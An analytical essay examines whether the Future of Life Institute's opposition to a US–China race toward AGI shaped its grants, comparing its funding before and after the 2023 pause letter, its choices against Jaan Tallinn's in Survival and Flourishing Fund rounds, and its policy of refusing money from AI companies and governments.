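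FLI has kept working internationally, though with less publicity. It opened a hub on global governance in 2026 and lists promoting a global AI agreement among its main projects. Aguirre also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate group of more than 50 organisations with FLI on its steering committee. One of the coalition's five areas of work is cooperation among "middle powers", which it describes as countries beyond the US and China. Such countries could press the two leaders to negotiate, and the Netherlands and Taiwan have some control over the supply of advanced chips. But middle powers can't stop a race between the US and China unless at least one of the two agrees.

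## How far the anti-race stance explains whom FLI funded

FLI's opposition to an AGI race clearly influenced a few of its programmes, but these account for a small share of its grants. This opposition may also explain why FLI stopped giving general support to technical research groups in mid-2023. Most of its later money went to policy groups, journalists and campaigners, whom FLI might have funded simply because it wanted AI regulated.

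### What would count as evidence

FLI would probably have funded some of the same groups if it had no opinion on racing. Four things would suggest that the stance made a difference:

- calls for applications that name the race
- conditions that make sense only for a funder opposed to racing
- a change in the subjects of grants after March 2023, when FLI published the pause letter
- no money for groups with the competition-first view, even when FLI had the chance to fund them

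FLI's calls for proposals give some support to the idea that its opposition to an AGI race influenced whom it funded. In 2021 the only arms race FLI mentioned was in autonomous weapons, but the US–China fellowships and the call for religious projects both mention a race to build advanced AI. Grantees don't always take up that theme, though, and none of the 16 religious projects mentions a race between countries in its summary.

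The condition about jobs at AI companies is better evidence, because it puts off some good researchers, and a funder that only wanted more safety research would have no reason to do that. But it probably applies to at most nine people, the technical fellows chosen since 2024.

### Grants before and after the pause letter

The table covers the period since Buterin's gift. A grant counts as "before" if FLI made it in 2021 or 2022, or if full applications were due before the letter. The nuclear war projects therefore count as "before", though FLI probably chose them after the letter. The table includes only the stipends for fellowships, and uses FLI's announced budgets for the nuclear, power concentration, public engagement and religious calls. Sums are in millions of dollars.

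| Kind of work | Grants before | Sum | Grants after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 12 | 2.5 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Governance research and training | 1 | 0.5 | 13 | 6.8 |
| International limits and US–China work | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2.3 |
| Journalism and culture | 4 | 7.4 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Advocacy and public engagement | 1 | 0.1 | 34 | 7.8 |
| Concentrated power (several kinds of work) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4.0 |
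| Other dangers, and AI for development | 12 | 5.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Total | 30 | 15.5 | 108 | 27.9 |

(The later sums leave out about $3.3 million, which went to nine of the 2023 grantees, and two grants from 2025. The budget for public engagement also pays for the dialogue with China, which the table counts as international work.)

Grants for work on international limits and China grew from none to 18, a sixth of the total, as we would expect from the anti-race stance. But they were small, and together made up about 7% of the roughly $31 million FLI gave or offered after the letter. Nearly half of that 7% was for chips that can prove how their owners use them. If we count the chips as technical research instead, only about $1.3 million is left.

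FLI was already funding the subject in 2018, before it opposed an AGI race, and gave it a larger share then, about a quarter of that year's round. Its later stance did not make the subject a large part of the budget.

Advocacy changed the most, going from one grant to 34 and from under 1% of the money to about a quarter. The anti-race stance could explain this too, since only governments can stop a race. But a funder that wanted safer chatbots or stronger unions would also pay for campaigns, and most of these grantees work on such issues.

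Technical research fell from 40% of the grants before the letter to 14% after it, but its share of the money hardly changed, going from 16% to at least 18%. Journalism and culture had a high share before the letter mostly because FLI gave $6.2 million to the news website that its own president ran.

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the table counts the Center for AI Safety's 2023 grant as technical, though the center does both technical research and advocacy. Reclassifying a few such grants would not change the main pattern.

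### The change during 2023

FLI made its 2023 grants, which look like a mixture of technical and policy work, in two quite different batches. Most came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, using the same assessor process that FLI used for the chip research in 2024. FLI and Tallinn were the donors in two of the fund's rounds in 2023, and 13 of the 16 recipients described on FLI's *2023 Grants* page took part in at least one.

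The first round supported 29 organisations, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). They included all six technical groups on FLI's list. The announcement doesn't separate FLI's money from Tallinn's, but FLI's records show how much it gave to some of them. For example, the round gave Redwood Research $1,098,000, and the Future of Life Institute's *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023), published that July, records a grant of $500,000.

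Several of these grants fit badly with a campaign to stop AI companies. FLI paid the Alignment Research Center to develop tests of how dangerous a model is, partly so that companies could make commitments based on the results. That work is most useful if the companies keep building models. Redwood Research studied safety methods that might still work on superhuman systems, and another grantee, Ought, was building a research assistant out of language models.

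Applications for the second round were due on 27 June, three months after the pause letter. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023), FLI and Tallinn each issued their own statement of priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published the results with a separate column for each donor. These allow an unusually direct comparison because both donors saw the same applicants and heard from the same assessors. The table shows all four of FLI's grants and some of Tallinn's, in thousands of dollars.

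| Applicant | Work | FLI | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advising the British government on extreme risks | 769 | 60 |
| The Future Society | AI governance | 365 | 11 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Risks from US–China competition | 252 | 1 |
| AI Impacts | Forecasting and AI strategy | 162 | 179 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy on AI risk | 0 | 893 |
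| SecureDNA | Preventing misuse of synthetic DNA | 0 | 803 |
| Timaeus | Technical safety research | 0 | 426 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology policy, from the American right | 0 | 189 |

(Tallinn's column shows what the round recommended. Some applicants, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had already received larger advance grants, which replaced these sums.)

FLI gave its entire $1,548,000 to groups working on policy, strategy or relations between countries. It gave nothing to technical research, although it had supported six technical groups in the previous round. Of all FLI's grants to organisations, the one to the Oxford China Policy Lab fits the anti-race stance most closely. FLI paid for almost all of that grant. The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) describes the group's main goal as reducing the global risk from competition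 between the US and China.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Four grants are a small sample. Tallinn also sits on FLI's board, so the two donors could have agreed to divide the applicants between them. And FLI turned down some policy work that Tallinn funded, such as the AI governance team at the research group Rethink Priorities.

Still, FLI's later grants followed the same pattern. Its lists of grants to organisations for 2024 and 2025 include no technical safety laboratory. It still funded individual technical fellows and some technical projects through its funding calls, but it no longer gave laboratories general support. FLI made this change in the months after the pause letter, more than a year before Tegmark published his full argument against racing China.

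### What the published lists leave out

These figures cover only the grants that can be identified, and FLI has paid out much more. Nobody outside FLI can classify the untraced $180.9 million from 2022. The totals for 2025 have a similar gap. FLI's six grants with known amounts that year come to $3.8 million. Adding the full budgets of the power concentration and public engagement calls brings the total to $12.8 million, less than half of the $26.7 million in grants that FLI recorded.

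The other $13.9 million might have gone into a donor-advised fund or to groups that FLI hasn't listed. The shift towards advocacy was larger than the table shows if most of that money went to campaigns, and smaller if it went to research.

The 2024 tax return also differs from FLI's list for that year. Grantable shows that the largest recipient was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $2.5 million. The foundation ran the donor-advised fund FLI used in 2018, so this money probably went into a fund rather than directly to a project. It was about 40% of the $6.1 million that FLI appeared to give to outside organisations in 2024.

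The return also includes $365,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 for Longview Philanthropy, neither of which is on FLI's 2024 list. The Berkeley group often receives money on behalf of smaller projects, including the Oxford China Policy Lab, so it is hard to tell from its name what the money was for. FLI's list also has a $250,000 grant to Encode that is not among the largest payments in the return, so a donor-advised fund probably paid it.

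### Money, progress and staff

Buterin's gift explains how much FLI could spend, but not what it chose to fund. In the two years after the 2021 gift, FLI spent money on technical fellows, nuclear winter, biodiversity and a news website, so the money alone does not seem to have changed its interests. The gift does explain why FLI could add new subjects without giving up many old ones, and why it could afford to advertise.

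Faster progress in AI is a stronger rival explanation. GPT-4 came out just before the pause letter and helped cause it, so a change in FLI's funding in spring 2023 could be a reaction to either. Anyone who expected AGI within a few years would have had less faith in research that takes a decade and more interest in laws, whether or not they worried about a race.

Other donors moved in the same direction. In 2023 Tallinn gave $20,000 to the protest group PauseAI and $118,900 to two other projects calling for a moratorium. In 2025 he supported Encode, the journalism centre Tarbell and the Center for Humane Technology, all of which FLI had also funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes separate "Fairness" and "Freedom" tracks with their own assessors, which resembles FLI's attempt to attract people with different politics.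 Much of FLI's turn to advocacy was therefore probably part of a wider change among AI safety funders.

Progress in AI explains the US–China fellowships less well. A funder worried about AGI could have paid for more domestic policy work, as FLI mostly did. It would fund research on cooperation between the two countries only if it thought their relationship mattered to the outcome. A funder could think that without opposing a race, but FLI's call specifically mentions a race in which countries cut corners on safety.

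Programme staff probably influenced the form of the grants. FLI launched its Futures programme in 2023, and that programme produced the calls on global institutions and development goals and the work with religious groups. In 2024 FLI paid the programme's director, Emilia Javorsky, $260,134, more than either of its policy directors. Without her programme, FLI might have spent the same money on lobbyists. But staff influence explains the choice of partners better than the general direction, since the board decides which programmes to keep.

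### Tallinn's change of mind and his investments

On a November 2023 podcast that Bordelon quotes, Jaan Tallinn described the researchers he had supported for a decade as doing the AI companies' "homework". He thought it was becoming clear that their work would not be ready in time, so he planned to focus on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists, while still supporting the researchers.

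This fits FLI's grants well. The tests the Alignment Research Center was developing are a good example of such homework, and FLI funded no similar group after the first round of 2023. But Tallinn has one of five votes, and he made the statement after FLI had already changed course. His own donations changed much less. In the second round of 2023 he was the one who kept paying for technical research, and in 2025 he gave $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and smaller sums to many technical groups.

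Tallinn's expectation that safety research will be late is also part of the case against racing. If the research were about to succeed, a race would be much less dangerous, and FLI would have less reason to oppose one. The two explanations differ only in what they predict about other countries. Someone who only expects the research to be late might be content with American regulation, while an opponent of racing also needs an agreement with China. Tallinn's explanation is enough to account for most of FLI's grants, but not for about 7% of the money.

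Tallinn has a large financial interest in AI companies. He was an early investor in DeepMind and served on its board, and he led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. By November 2026, after Anthropic had listed its shares, the press estimated his fortune at over $20 billion. He has said he isn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work.

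The Future of Life Institute states that Tallinn is under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. Its finances page links to the policy but does not explain how it applies to a director who has invested in an AI company. An explanation would be useful because FLI discourages its own fellows from taking jobs at Anthropic.

There is little sign that Tallinn's investments softened FLI's position. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce Anthropic's value, yet he signed both the pause letter and the 2025 statement calling for such a ban. Critics of licensing could answer that strict rules short of a ban would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. But FLI has demanded much more than licensing, and after he announced his change of focus, it gave little money to the kind of technical research that Anthropic could use.

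### Grants to security-minded groups

None of FLI's known grants went to a group whose main aim is for the US to beat China to AGI. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the anti-race stance explains whom FLI funded, because FLI doesn't accept unsolicited applications. Few such groups had a chance to apply, and those that could may have expected a refusal.

The second round of 2023 is more informative, because the Foundation for American Innovation did apply. Tallinn gave it $189,000 and FLI gave it nothing. But Tallinn supported 33 applicants in that part of the round and FLI supported only four, so FLI's refusal may have had nothing to do with China.

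FLI has supported projects at several groups that work closely with governments on security, such as the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Security and Technology. Officials at these groups' events may well believe that America must stay ahead, but the projects do not depend on that belief. An opponent of racing has good reason to fund them, since it needs to persuade the people responsible for defence.

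Belfield's plan for an allied AI project is harder to reconcile with the stance, though FLI paid only $15,000 for it.

Another borderline case is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a security think tank in Washington. Its AI governance project received $291,000 in the first round of 2023, when FLI and Tallinn were the only donors. FLI does not list the grant, so the money probably came from Tallinn. He also gave $1 million in 2025 to a technology and security centre at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. FLI is not known to have funded RAND.

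These examples suggest that FLI is more selective than Tallinn about security groups. They do not prove that FLI rejects groups for being too keen to compete, because it has never published such a rule. Its only written condition of this kind concerns fellows who join AI companies.

### Comparison with other funders

FLI is a medium-sized funder of work on AI risk. In 2024 it recorded $7.3 million in grants, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund arranged about $24 million, including $1 million from FLI. In 2025 FLI's grants came to $26.7 million, about three-quarters of the fund's $34.9 million round that year, a figure from Granted AI's *Survival and Flourishing Fund AI Safety Grant*.

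The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since moved further ahead. It expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, but its listed grants for the year total about $54 million. A little over half of that came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who joined Tallinn as a donor. The total excludes about $9 million that the fund lists separately, probably pledges to match other donations.

Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is a much larger grantmaker than FLI. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $5.3 million in a single grant, more than ten times what FLI gave Redwood that year. So FLI could not have changed the direction of technical safety research much by staying in the field or leaving it. A few million dollars can matter more to groups that larger funders neglect, such as religious organizations or unions.

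The three funders also try to influence governments in different ways. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked in the departments of Defense and State, which handle much of America's rivalry with China. A fellow there can give advice on safety but can hardly campaign against the department's own policy. FLI works mostly from outside government, through lobbying, advertising and grants to campaigners.

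Some of FLI's grantees, however, were insiders. By March 2024, four groups that had received its money were advising the new US AI Safety Institute, and several were involved in Britain's plans for AI safety.

On China, the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports a wider range of views. In 2026 its donors gave:

- $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI
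- $1.4 million to the Oxford China Policy Lab
- $1.0 million to the Foundation for American Innovation

This variety arises partly because the fund tends to support an applicant if even one assessor is enthusiastic, so groups that disagree with each other can all receive money. FLI chooses most of its grants itself, and its board has a settled position.

FLI's portfolio is therefore narrower, but it does not put more money into US–China work. The Oxford China Policy Lab received over five times as much from Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2026 as FLI gave it in 2023. FLI's lists of grants to organisations don't include PauseAI, although PauseAI's position is closer to FLI's than almost any other group's. PauseAI would have been an obvious choice if opposition to racing had been FLI's main test for grants. However, one winner of FLI's public engagement call does campaign for an international moratorium.

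### The money FLI refuses

FLI accepts no donations from large technology companies, companies trying to build AGI, or any government. It names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. Musk gave FLI most of its early grant money, before he started his own AGI company. FLI does not say whether it would also refuse personal gifts from these companies' owners or investors.

Refusing government money fits FLI's position on China. An American agency that funded AI work would probably expect it to serve American interests, and Chinese officials would have more reason to distrust the results. An organisation that wants both countries to accept limits is more believable if neither government funds it.

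These refusals have cost FLI very little so far, because it lives on its endowment. FLI plausibly argues that the endowment helps it pursue its mission "without compromise". Its position is popular in its own polls but unpopular with AI companies, their investors and officials who see China as a rival. Many of the people rich enough to replace Buterin's money made their fortunes in technology. A group that depended on them might have dropped its opposition to AGI, or at least avoided naming five companies that its fellows should not join.

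A group can hold this position without an endowment, though. PauseAI's position is similar, and it relies on donations, some from Tallinn, whose wealth comes partly from Anthropic. Its donors can stop giving if they change their minds, an option FLI's largest donor did not have when he objected in 2026.

FLI can stay independent only while its money lasts. If the Lightcone Foundation runs low and there is no other large reserve, FLI will have to shrink or find new donors. Refusing money from AI companies will become expensive only at that point.
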